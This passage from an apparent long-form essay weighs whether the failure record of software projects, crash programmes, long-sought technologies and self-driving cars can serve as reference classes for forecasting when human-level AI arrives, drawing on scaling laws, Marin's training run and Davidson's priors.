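Labour is harder to measure because AI companies don't publish person-years for each model, but the author lists of their technical reports give a rough idea. Google's report on Gemini 2.5, a family of models from 2025, lists more than 3,000 authors. If each of them had worked on it for a year, the total would be close to Turing's 3,000 person-years and well below the 5,000 for OS/360.

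That sum is rough. Some of the authors probably contributed for only a few weeks, and the list leaves out many people whose earlier work the models depend on, including the chip designers. Other teams are also much smaller. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed about 200 authors for its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters. A forecaster therefore can't infer the size of the staff from the size of the model.

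The total also depends on where the project begins and ends. Three thousand people working for ten years on one model after another would put in 30,000 person-years, six times as many as OS/360 took. Counted as one project, that could be the largest software project ever. But the work would consist of many projects, each with its own budget and schedule and each producing a usable model. Researchers who study software failure would count them separately, as they would the successive versions of Windows.

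### Chips, buildings and software

Total spending on AI is very large. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, 77% more than the year before. That is about 22 times the cost of the largest project in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's sample, which was $33 billion, but it combines the plans of four companies, whose data centres also run web shops, advertising and other firms' software. Stargate, a plan for data centres that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, is closer to a single project. They said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, about 15 times the cost of the largest project in the sample.

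Most of this money buys buildings, chips and electrical equipment. Delays in any of these could hold up AI, but the record of software projects isn't good evidence about how long it takes to build a power supply. Hardware spending can also grow without making the software much more complicated. A company that orders 20,000 identical chips instead of 10,000 roughly doubles its chip bill, but its programmers may have to change fairly little of the code.

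In a 2024 study of four large language models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing each one. By its estimate, staff costs for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, were tens of millions of dollars per model, which is less than the average cost of a project in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's sample.

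Costs have risen since then. Epoch AI found that the cost of training the most demanding models had grown about 2.4 times a year. If a model's staff cost $50 million in 2023 and that cost grew at the same rate, it would reach 50 × 2.4³, or about $690 million, by 2026. That is four times the cost of the average project in the sample but about a fiftieth of the largest, which cost $33 billion. Reaching $33 billion would take over four more years at that rate, and staff costs may well grow more slowly than spending on chips.

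### The measure behind the failure rates

Studies of software failure mostly measured project size by money or labour. The Standish Group's largest size class in 2011 began at $10 million of labour, Flyvbjerg and colleagues sorted projects by estimated cost, and the Dutch survey used person-months. Kassan measured size in lines of code, but none of the main failure rates are based on that measure. A forecaster who wants to combine premise 3 with those rates therefore has to show that human-level AI would be the largest project by budget or by labour.

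Human-level AI would probably be the largest software project by total budget, if the budget includes the data centres. Including them is reasonable enough, since IT budgets often cover some hardware, but few if any of the projects in the samples spent as large a share of their money on it. No single model so far appears to have been the largest project by software labour. The claim could become true by that measure if models keep getting more expensive, or if people count a decade of them as one project.

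An AI project would be a large software project even if it were not the largest. A model whose staff cost $690 million would be well inside the Standish Group's top size class, and if large projects do fail more often, its developers should expect a higher chance of failure than the average software team. The forecast would then start from the failure rate of that class rather than from an extrapolation to a program 25 million times as long as Windows.

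## Do trained systems belong with software projects?

Premise 4 classifies a project to build human-level AI as a software project. One way to test this is to ask whether each known cause of software project failure could affect a training run, the engineering around it, or neither.

### Five causes of failure

*Why Did Your Project Fail?*, an article in Communications of the ACM, analysed 70 software projects that developers considered failures. Most were small, and 60% had fewer than ten developers. The estimates were bad in 81% of the projects, and the delivery date was set without adequate requirements in 73%. The analysis left out successful projects, so it can't show how many of those also began with bad estimates. But Charette (2005) listed many of the same causes, and ten years later IEEE Spectrum's *Lessons from a Decade of IT Failures* concluded that the causes hadn't changed.

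Requirements that are wrong or keep changing are expensive because programmers often discover the problem late. In one of Charette's examples, a company has branches in several countries, but the programmers of its purchasing system assume that every order comes from the main office, so the system gets the taxes and contracts wrong. Correcting an error after release can cost 100 times as much as correcting it during development. Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, mostly avoids the problem of wrong or changing requirements. The optimisation program adjusts the model's parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and that goal stays the same throughout the run. The engineering around the run still has the problem, because developers keep changing the data and users keep asking for new features.

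Coordination gets harder as a team grows. Ten programmers form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while 100 programmers form 4,950. This is part of the reason for Brooks's law, the principle that adding people to a late software project makes it later. A developer enlarges a training run mainly by adding chips rather than people, but the people who write the code for those chips still have to coordinate. Google's Gemini 2.5 report lists 3,000 authors, who could form about 4.5 million pairs, though most of those pairs presumably never needed to talk.

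Late integration means teams build parts separately and find out near the end that the parts don't work together. Charette's example is air traffic control, which depends on connections among dozens of networks. This problem hardly arises inside a neural network, because the optimisation program adjusts all the parameters together from the first step. But the data, the training code and the chips have to work together before a run can start, and the finished model has to work with other programs.

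Unrealistic estimates are less of a problem for training runs than for the work around them. The length of a run can mostly be calculated by multiplying the number of steps by the time per step and adding an allowance for broken hardware, but nobody can calculate how long it will take to invent a better training method. Charette also describes managers who promise too much in order to get funding. AI companies compete for investors' money, so the strategic bias that Flyvbjerg found in public projects could affect the dates these companies announce.

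The last cause is replacing a system that people are already using. American air traffic controllers had to keep directing aircraft while their agency tried to replace their system. A model in training doesn't replace a system in use, and if the run fails, customers can keep using the old model. This cause therefore mainly affects organisations that install the finished system, rather than the training run or most of the engineering around it.

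### Programs that nobody writes

Karpathy made an early case for treating trained systems separately from hand-written ones in his essay *Software 2.0* (2017). He called hand-written systems Software 1.0 and trained systems Software 2.0. In Software 2.0, the programmer sets a goal, such as winning games of Go, and writes a rough outline of a neural network. The computer then searches for parameters that achieve the goal. Most of the source code is the data, and training does the job of a compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run.

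This changes how people fix and enlarge a program. If a network fails on a rare type of case, the team adds examples of that type to the data and trains it again. To make the network run twice as fast, the team can remove half the channels (parallel parts of each layer) and retrain, though the results will be slightly worse. Making the same trade in a large hand-written program might require a new design. Making a network bigger is similarly easy to describe, though it may be extremely expensive. Karpathy expected that AGI would certainly be made by training.

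He also warned that people can't easily tell how a large network works, and that it can fail silently, for example by picking up a bias from its data. His argument that optimisation replaces programming applies only where people can test a program's performance repeatedly and with little effort, as they can with a game of Go. Some intellectual work meets that condition, but a lot of it doesn't. A historian, for example, may need years to find out whether a book was any good.

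### Forecasting a training run

The best evidence for treating training runs as a separate class from software projects is that developers can sometimes forecast the result before paying for the run. They usually forecast the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. Developers average this over a large sample of text kept out of the training data.

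A scaling law describes how the loss falls as the developer uses more computation. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that the developer estimates from small runs. The loss can't fall below *c*, which is above zero because even a perfect model can't reliably predict how a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" will end.

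Suppose a developer does three small training runs and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Operations | Loss | Fall from the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.70 | – |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.10 | 0.60 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.68 | 0.42 |

The second fall is 0.7 times the first. If this continues, the next three tenfold increases will lower the loss by about 0.29, 0.21 and 0.14, so a run with 10²³ operations should reach 2.04. If the falls continue forever, they add up to another 0.98, which puts the floor at 1.70. The full law is

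*L* = 2.00 × (*C*/10¹⁸)^(−0.155) + 1.70

The three small runs together use about a 900th of the computation of the large one, so the forecast costs the developer very little. If the large run's result is 2.5 instead of the predicted 2.04, something has probably gone wrong.

This forecast depends heavily on the floor. A power law fitted to the same three results without a floor predicts a loss of about 1.64, which is below the floor. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* warns that a fit without a floor predicts too low a loss for very large runs.

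OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an example. The company fitted a law of this form to models trained with at most a 10,000th of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after the main run started, it forecast GPT-4's final loss without using partial results, and it reported that the forecast was close. It didn't publish the law's constants, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. A company might also be less willing to publish a forecast that failed.

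A later forecast avoids some of these problems. Marin, a project that develops language models in public, trained a series of models called Delphi. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's 2026 description of one of them, the team registered its forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual value. Making the forecast took 1/300 as much computation as training the model.

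Hardly any software manager can build a payroll system at a 300th of its full size and use it to calculate how well the full system will work. Samuel Bowman, an AI researcher, called such precise prediction "unusual in the history of software" in a passage that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. Bowman thought it let teams propose training runs costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the results would be valuable.

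Forecasters can still be too confident. In a simulation for *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (2026), standard 95% intervals for larger runs contained the results only 61% of the time. The usual method assumes that the chosen formula is correct, which is least certain far beyond the data. Predicting the cancellation rate of $10 billion projects from much smaller ones is difficult for the same reason, but AI developers can check their extrapolations every time they train a larger model.

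A scaling law also predicts how much computation a developer needs to reach a given loss, but not when the developer will have it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published laws and finds that nearly all those without a floor on the loss have an exponent of about 0.05. At that exponent, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. A developer that quadrupled its computation every year would need ten years to reach that amount, and one that doubled it every year would need twenty. Delays in building data centres or raising money can therefore make AI late even if every training run goes to plan.

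### From loss to abilities

A forecast of loss is useful for predicting human-level AI only if loss also predicts what a model can do. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a decline.

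Later research suggests that such surprises are common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. Scores on the others fell, jumped suddenly, moved up and down or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the setup could also change the pattern. For example, scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used a different number of answer choices.

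Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that test accuracy follows a simple power law in computation if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that models trained with the same computation but on different data perform differently. When the data is the same, models with equal loss tend to have similar abilities, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), although a lower loss doesn't always bring a better score. A team that keeps its method fixed can therefore forecast more reliably than an outsider who compares models from different companies, but leading developers keep changing their methods to improve their models.

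Another problem is that small models may get almost every answer wrong on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by giving the models hints. They showed a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token, and measured how the score rose as the hints got bigger. They fitted one formula relating the score to model size and hint size, then set the hint size to zero to forecast how a large model would score on its own.

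They tested this on the Delphi models with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest model got 25.9% right. The usual method, using models with at most a thousandth of its computation, forecast a score 13 percentage points too low, while the new one came within 3 points. Across several families of models and three tests, the new method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

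The usual forecast for Delphi was too pessimistic, and so was extrapolating from the earlier trend on Hindsight Neglect. Two cases can't establish a general bias, but they show that surprises in AI aren't always delays. Software projects can also finish under budget, but programs rarely turn out to have abilities nobody planned for. Bowman (2023) argued in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that many important behaviours emerge unpredictably as companies invest more in these models, even though their overall improvement is predictable.

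### What the loss leaves out

These tests all have known answers, and the hints require either worked solutions or a stronger model. Nobody has a worked solution for running a company for five years or finding a new law of physics. No agreed test covers everything that human-level AI would have to do. Developers can state the goal of pretraining exactly, which is to predict the next token, but that goal is only a substitute for what they want.

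For example, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that language models will do worse on rare tasks than on common ones, even if the rare tasks are no more complex. Rare tasks contribute little to the average loss, so a model could have a low average loss and still do poorly on many of them. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) used 255 models to study this kind of unevenness and found that the effect of greater scale on performance varied across academic subjects and varieties of English.

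The difficulty of specifying requirements is a strong reason to count trained systems as software projects. Failed projects often begin with inadequate requirements, and a project to build human-level AI may begin with even worse ones. A training run can reach its target loss and still produce a model that can't do the work. The developers then have to find out what is missing, collect data or write exercises for it, and train again. This could happen many times, and a scaling law for loss doesn't predict how many.

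The comparison is limited, though, because a language model that falls short of human level can still be useful for writing or programming, so its developer can sell it and pay for the next attempt. Sainsbury's, by contrast, got little use out of a supply-chain system that didn't do what its stores needed.

### The code around the model

A trained model also needs a great deal of ordinary software. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues described the problems that they and other Google engineers had with such systems. Technical debt means shortcuts that save time now but make later work harder. They thought a mature system might contain at most 5% machine learning code. The rest would be "glue code", which gets data into and out of the learning program. The 5% figure was more an illustration than a measurement, and it predates today's large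 language models. But the main point still holds, even for a program as small as Karpathy's nanochat.

Learning systems also have a kind of mistake that ordinary programming tools don't catch. Sculley and colleagues summed up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their examples, a shop changes its product numbers, and for a while its model gets both the old and the new ones. A year later, a programmer deletes the code that supplies the old numbers because they look useless. But the model still relies on them for some products, so its predictions suddenly get worse. A compiler can detect missing code, but not a model's dependence on a column of data.

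They also wrote that results from small experiments "rarely reflect the reality at full scale", which seems to contradict the successful forecasts of loss. But OpenAI said a core part of the GPT-4 project was building infrastructure that behaved predictably at different scales. If that is right, the forecasts work partly because engineers have already done difficult software engineering well, so scaling laws don't free a developer from that work.

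Newer training methods need even more hand-written software. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and the optimisation program strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. To teach a model to repair programs, developers need an environment where it can edit code, and tests that decide whether the repair worked. If a test accepts a bad repair, training makes bad repairs more likely. Developers may need thousands of such environments, and each is a small software project whose requirements they can get wrong. But they can build the environments separately, so one bad environment needn't hold up the others.

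Lanier's problem with protocols returns with agents, which are models that use other programs to carry out tasks. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) found enough faults to classify them by type, but its classification doesn't measure how often agent projects fail.

### A pretraining run

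Marin kept an unusually detailed record of a training run that went wrong. It was training a model with 32 billion parameters, mostly by scaling up a recipe that had worked for one with 8 billion. The loss kept jumping and then recovering. The team limited how much the optimisation program could change the model at each step, but this only made the jumps smaller. At step 80,000, about 42% of the way through the eventual run, the jumps became impossible to avoid.

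The team first tried to repair the optimiser's records and then tried a different optimiser, but neither worked for long. It finally changed the design of the network, adding a step that keeps some internal values from growing too large, and the jumps stopped. The team had considered this step at the start but had left it out, partly because of what it called "hubris" from the success of the smaller model. A trial with 70 billion parameters had also been stable, which gave the team another reason to expect no trouble.

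A basic design flaw discovered late can end an ordinary software project. Marin found such a flaw after training its model on 2.7 trillion tokens. It copied the existing parameters into a new design, and the loss recovered after only about 10 billion more tokens.

Two more mistakes appeared in the final phase, in which the team trained the model on better data. Questions from the GSM8K test had got into the training data through an old file. The team had changed its code to leave the file out, but a copy from before the change was still on its computers. The leak lowered the score, because the leaked questions were formatted differently from those in the test. The program that shuffled the data also wrongly put similar texts close together. The team fixed both problems and repeated the final phase, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%.

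The abandoned phase used about 1.07 trillion tokens and the finished model used 6.44 trillion, so the repeat added about 17% to the training, ignoring some short diagnostic runs. That is a moderate overrun by the standards of software projects, and the resulting model was still useful. Its average score was two points higher than that of OLMo 2 32B, previously the best base model with open data and training code.

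The old file and the bad shuffle are ordinary software errors. The instability is harder to classify, since the code did what the programmers told it to do. None of the trouble came from changing customer requirements or from replacing a system in use. The team could also see from its measurements that something was wrong while it still had time to act. Marin is a single open project, and a secretive company's work on a much larger model may go differently, but this run doesn't fully support either side of the argument. The record of software projects is a good guide to mistakes and repeated work, but it may overstate the chance of a late collapse.

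### A coding agent

Suppose a company has a trained model and wants to sell an agent that writes and repairs programs. It still needs software that gives the model the right files, runs the code the model writes, stops the model from deleting anything important and charges the customer. Programmers have to build most of this software in the usual way, so changing requirements and late integration can affect it like any other software product.

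Some of the program may also be plain-English instructions to a language model, which Karpathy called Software 3.0 in a talk that Trencseni (2025) summarised in *Karpathy*. English instructions are quick to write but don't have an exact meaning. If the company replaces its model with a better one, the new model may follow the same instructions differently, so the programmers have to test everything again. Bowman thought in 2023 that nobody had a reliable technique for steering these models.

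The agent therefore belongs mostly with other software products. But a small team can release a product like this early and improve it every few weeks, which is how the more successful projects in the CHAOS reports worked. The record is a reason to expect some features to be late, but a much weaker reason to expect that the company will never have a working agent.

### A hospital

Suppose a hospital then buys the agent to connect its patient records with the programs in its laboratory and pharmacy. All five causes of failure can now affect the project. Doctors and pharmacists may want different things, several departments and suppliers have to coordinate, and the connections may fail when they are first tested together. The managers may have promised a date to get funding. The hospital has to keep treating patients throughout, so it can't switch off the old system for a month.

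Testing is difficult even for short programs. Charette quoted a textbook calculation that a 100-line program can have 10¹⁴ paths through it, which would take 3,170 years to test at one path per millisecond. A coding agent can write the 100 lines much faster than a person, but a hospital still has to decide whether to trust them to calculate a patient's dose.

Buying a finished product also leaves much of the expense still to come. In 2005, Charette reported that computerising health records for Britain's National Health Service was likely to cost more than $14.3 billion to develop and another $50.8 billion, or 78% of the total, to deploy. These were forecasts for one enormous project that didn't involve language models, but they suggest how much work can remain after the software is written.

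The hospital's installation project belongs fully in the class of software projects, and its managers should use the record of overruns when they plan. But its delays have little effect on when human-level AI arrives. If a system can do the work of nearly every profession, human-level AI already exists, even if this hospital needs another six years to install the system. The software record therefore applies best to installation, which is the part of the work that least affects the arrival date.

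### Dividing the forecast

Premise 4 is true of some parts of an AI project and false of others, so a forecaster shouldn't apply one overrun percentage to the whole plan. Suppose a developer has a five-year plan for human-level AI, with one year of training runs, two years of building data pipelines, environments and tools, and two years of research into methods that nobody has yet. The average schedule overrun of 25% from the Norwegian survey would add six months to the engineering. Marin's 17%, if it were typical, would add two months to the training. The plan would then take five years and eight months if the research took exactly two years. But research into unknown methods could take six months or twenty years, and the developer can't predict which from the software record or a scaling law.

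## Other reference classes, and how to choose among them

Under premise 5, forecasters should start from the record of a project's class, but a project to build human-level AI belongs to several classes. It is a software project, an attempt at a technology that people have wanted for decades and, if a government pays for it, possibly a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. The forecast depends on which class's record the forecaster uses.

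### One driver, two accident rates

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among reference classes the reference class problem, and Hans Reichenbach discussed it in a 1949 book on probability. Suppose an insurer finds that 12% of 19-year-old drivers and 4% of minivan drivers have an accident each year. Both rates are correct, and a 19-year-old who drives a minivan belongs to both classes. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The insurer can do this if it covers thousands of 19-year-olds who drive minivans. If it covers only three, it needs a theory of why people have accidents to choose between the two rates. If inexperience causes most accidents, 12% is the better guess.

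The narrowest reference class for human-level AI would be earlier projects that built it, but that class has no agreed members. Defining probability differently doesn't help much. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem of choosing a reference class isn't confined to people who think of probabilities as frequencies.

In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman guessed that Flyvbjerg would tell forecasters to pick more than one class and compare the statistics. If the classes agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more.

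### Reference class tennis

Forecasters who take an outside view of AI often disagree about which reference class to use. On the website LessWrong, for example, a user called taw put the belief that AI will transform the world in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, which he said had a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson instead chose a class of four past jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He extrapolated from these to a future economy that doubles every one to two weeks.

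The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He wrote that he could play too, by comparing self-improving AI with the origin of life. His objection was that the evidence for the outside view comes from a very different kind of problem. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline and finished one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had usually finished one day before. A forecaster who knows this can ignore a student's reasons for thinking the next essay will be different.

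Yudkowsky argued that predicting from past cases works if the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other. This is true of a student's new essay and the same student's earlier ones, but not of self-improving AI and the invention of farming.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection. He thought inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that people should compare abstractions by how reliable they are and how well others have done with them. Yudkowsky suspected people usually search for a reference class that supports what they already believe.

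Software projects do better on the barrel test than farming does, because they vary so much. Flyvbjerg's samples include a $1,500 customisation job and a $33 billion project. The engineering in an AI project could easily belong in the same barrel, but the research probably doesn't.

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people should stop using the term. He had heard them apply it to extrapolated trends, expert surveys, distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction, and plain intuition. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, yet all of them benefited from the good reputation of the experiments. He still liked reference classes, and wanted people to say which one they were using.

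One reviewer replied that people also misuse the word "truth", and that this is no reason to give it up. He added that remembering to take the outside view had often improved his predictions. Another reviewer thought the term marks a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. The first reviewer also suggested a milder version, in which people would merely consider saying something more specific. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his stronger proposal.

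The defenders also have some evidence from the political scientist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. Contestants had to choose among many possible reference classes, and the best contestants still predicted well. But most of the tournament questions were about the next year or so, and the organisers could check the answers. Nobody has a comparable record for predictions about unprecedented technology.

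### Reactors and solar farms

Even a forecaster who sticks to large projects has to choose a type. *How Big Things Get Done*, the 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and Gardner, gives these figures for cost:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share that overrun by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% |
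| Wind power | 13% | 7% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |

A $10 billion project would cost $22 billion with the average overrun for nuclear power, and $10.1 billion with the average for solar power.

Flyvbjerg and Gardner explain much of the difference by modularity, which means building something large from many copies of something small. A solar farm consists of panels that factories have already made millions of times. Workers get faster with each row, and a mistake in one row doesn't affect the others. A reactor often has a partly new design and always has a new site, and it generates no power until it is finished. This explanation is plausible, but reactors also face much stricter safety rules, so modularity may not explain the whole difference.

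Programmers spend their time on whatever is new in each system, which is the part most likely to go wrong. They can copy existing components for nothing, so the copies hardly appear in the budget, even though they can make software seem like the most modular product of all.

An AI project contains both kinds of work. A data centre with 100,000 identical chips is somewhat like a solar farm, though its power supply may not be. A company that trains a new model every few months also gets practice. Research is closer to the reactor, or worse, because nobody has yet built a human-level AI.

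### Crash programmes

People who expect human-level AI soon sometimes compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to Apollo, which put people on the Moon. Both projects were enormous, and Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak. Its success shows that projects of that size are not bound to fail.

The US Army took over work on the atomic bomb in 1942 and tested one in July 1945. The plan that President Roosevelt approved in December 1942 itemised about $500 million, and the final cost was about $2 billion, an overrun of 300% if the first figure was meant to cover everything. In 1961 President Kennedy promised a Moon landing before the end of the decade, and NASA achieved it in July 1969. NASA spent about $25 billion on Apollo, 25% more than the $20 billion its administrator had quoted. The US government didn't let the extra cost delay either project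 very much, so a large cost overrun doesn't imply that a technology will be late if the sponsor is willing to pay.

However, these two programmes are famous because they worked. The Soviet Union also tried to land people on the Moon, but its N1 rocket failed in all four test flights and the government abandoned it. In 1971 the United States launched a "war on cancer", and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year state programme to build computers that could reason and understand language. It fell well short of that goal, and it resembles a human-level AI project more closely than either American success does.

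The successful projects also began when scientists already understood the basic principle. Physicists had discovered fission in 1938, and by the end of 1942 they had a working reactor. The cancer campaigners had money but no comparable understanding of the disease. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI developers in 2026 are more like the physicists or the campaigners, and anyone who chooses the Manhattan Project as the reference class has assumed they are like the physicists.

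### Long-sought technologies

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most careful attempt to forecast AI from other technologies. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and knew only how much effort had gone into the field and that it hadn't yet succeeded.

He started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. If the first *n* trials have failed, the rule gives the next one a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of human-level AI is 1/66 for the next year and 20% by the end of 2036.

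Davidson thought this much too high. Before any failures the rule gives a chance of 1/2, so it would have told the founders of AI that they had a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. He replaced the 1/2 with a lower figure, the first-trial probability, which he based on reference classes. If that probability is 1/*N*, the chance in the next year after *n* failures is

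1/(*N* + *n*)

under his preferred setting for how quickly failures should change the estimate. Multiplying the chances of failure over the next *k* years cancels nearly everything, and leaves a chance of at least one success of

1 − (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

His central value for *N* was 300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%.

He used four classes to choose *N*. The last column below applies the formula to each of his values.

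| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4.2% to 12% |
| Technology that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |
| Technology that transforms work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

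Davidson considered the first class the most relevant, but he acknowledged that it was flawed because the list he drew on contained only successes. The 11 research efforts on that list took a median of 75 years. The conjectures have the best data, but he thought them the least like AI.

The choice of what counts as a trial affects the estimate as much as the choice of reference class. His central estimate is 4% if each trial is a calendar year, and 8% if each is a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done. It is 15% if trials are based on computing power, because he expected computing power to grow quickly, which would mean many trials in a few years. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

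The method also lets forecasters choose between classes by how well each one predicted the past. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to 1/50 and 1/1000. The first implied a 43% chance of no success in 64 years, and the second a 94% chance. Since there was no success in that time, the weights should change from 50:50 to about 32:68, which reduces the influence of the more optimistic class without eliminating it. The combined chance of success by 2036 is then about 5%.

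A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, called the method useless because AI research has no clear first trial. Davidson defended it by arguing that his results depended mainly on his inputs. When he instead modelled AI development as a sequence of steps, the yearly probabilities were within a factor of two of the originals after a few decades.

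More seriously, the method does not account for how close researchers seem to be. If nobody has built human-level AI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives a probability of 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%, for the following ten years. The estimate falls because fewer years remain, and it would have fallen by the same amount if language models had not improved since 2020. Davidson offered his figures as a starting point to be revised with further evidence, and a base rate should play the same role in premise 5.

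### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest single case. Their developers depended heavily on trained systems and missed their announced dates by years, but eventually sold rides to the public. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), used the delay as an argument about human-level AI. Elon Musk had predicted in 2015 that Tesla's cars would have "complete autonomy" by 2017. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, had hoped his son wouldn't need a driving licence in 2020, but by 2019 he expected driverless cars to join the traffic "over the next 30 to 50 years".

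Brooks reasoned that a human-level system could certainly drive a car, so if driving is 30 to 50 years away, human-level AI must be at least as far off. The logic is sound if the definition of human-level AI includes driving, but a definition that covers only intellectual work might exclude it. The conclusion is also only as reliable as Urmson's estimate for cars. Anyone who expects human-level AI in ten years should also expect it to solve driving by then, and will think Urmson was wrong.

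One of Brooks's readers quoted another interview, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over the following 30 to 50 years. Brooks answered that the early services would cover limited areas and wouldn't be cars that can drive anywhere at any time. Both had a point, but Urmson's range sounds more like a forecast of how long adoption will take than a forecast of when the technology will first work.

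When Brooks wrote, every experimental service on public roads still had a safety driver or steward on board. He correctly predicted that Tesla would have no truly driverless taxis at the end of 2020, but in October of that year Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. But Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024.

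The size of the delay depends on what counts as arrival. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could use self-driving cars within five years. The Phoenix service took eight years, 60% longer than he forecast, and open access in San Francisco took nearly twelve, about 135% longer. Musk's two-year forecast was much further off, since Tesla's first taxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025, still had an employee in the passenger seat.

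Brooks attributed the delay in self-driving cars to rare situations, in which a car that drives well on average can still fail. Language models have similar trouble with rare tasks. But a driving mistake can kill someone, while a programmer can run a model's faulty code in a test environment and ask the model to try again. Where mistakes do little harm, developers can release a system much earlier and improve it in use. The experience with cars therefore applies better to work such as surgery than to writing software.

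### Choosing a class

The table applies several of these records to the same ten-year plan, using the 25% average schedule overrun from the surveys of software projects.

| Record | Schedule overrun | Time a ten-year plan would take |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | none | 10 years |
| Software projects | 25% | 12.5 years |
| Driverless taxis, Phoenix | 60% | 16 years |
| Driverless taxis, San Francisco | 135% | 23.5 years |
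| Tesla's "complete autonomy" | at least 400% | at least 50 years |

The spread is so wide that the forecast depends mostly on the choice of class. The first test of a class is whether its members succeed or fail for the same reasons as the new project. Self-driving cars do well on this test, as do software projects for the engineering part of the work. Religious prophecies do badly because the reasons they failed have no obvious connection to whether a computer program works.

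A class also needs enough cases. Self-driving is really one case, even though several companies have worked on it, and other trained systems arrived sooner than expected. Another of Brooks's readers pointed out that in 2014 experts thought a program that could beat the best Go players was at least ten years away. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. There are thousands of software projects, but it is hard to find the ones that most resemble AI research. Limiting a class to cases with shared causes tends to make it smaller, as it did for the 19-year-old with a minivan.

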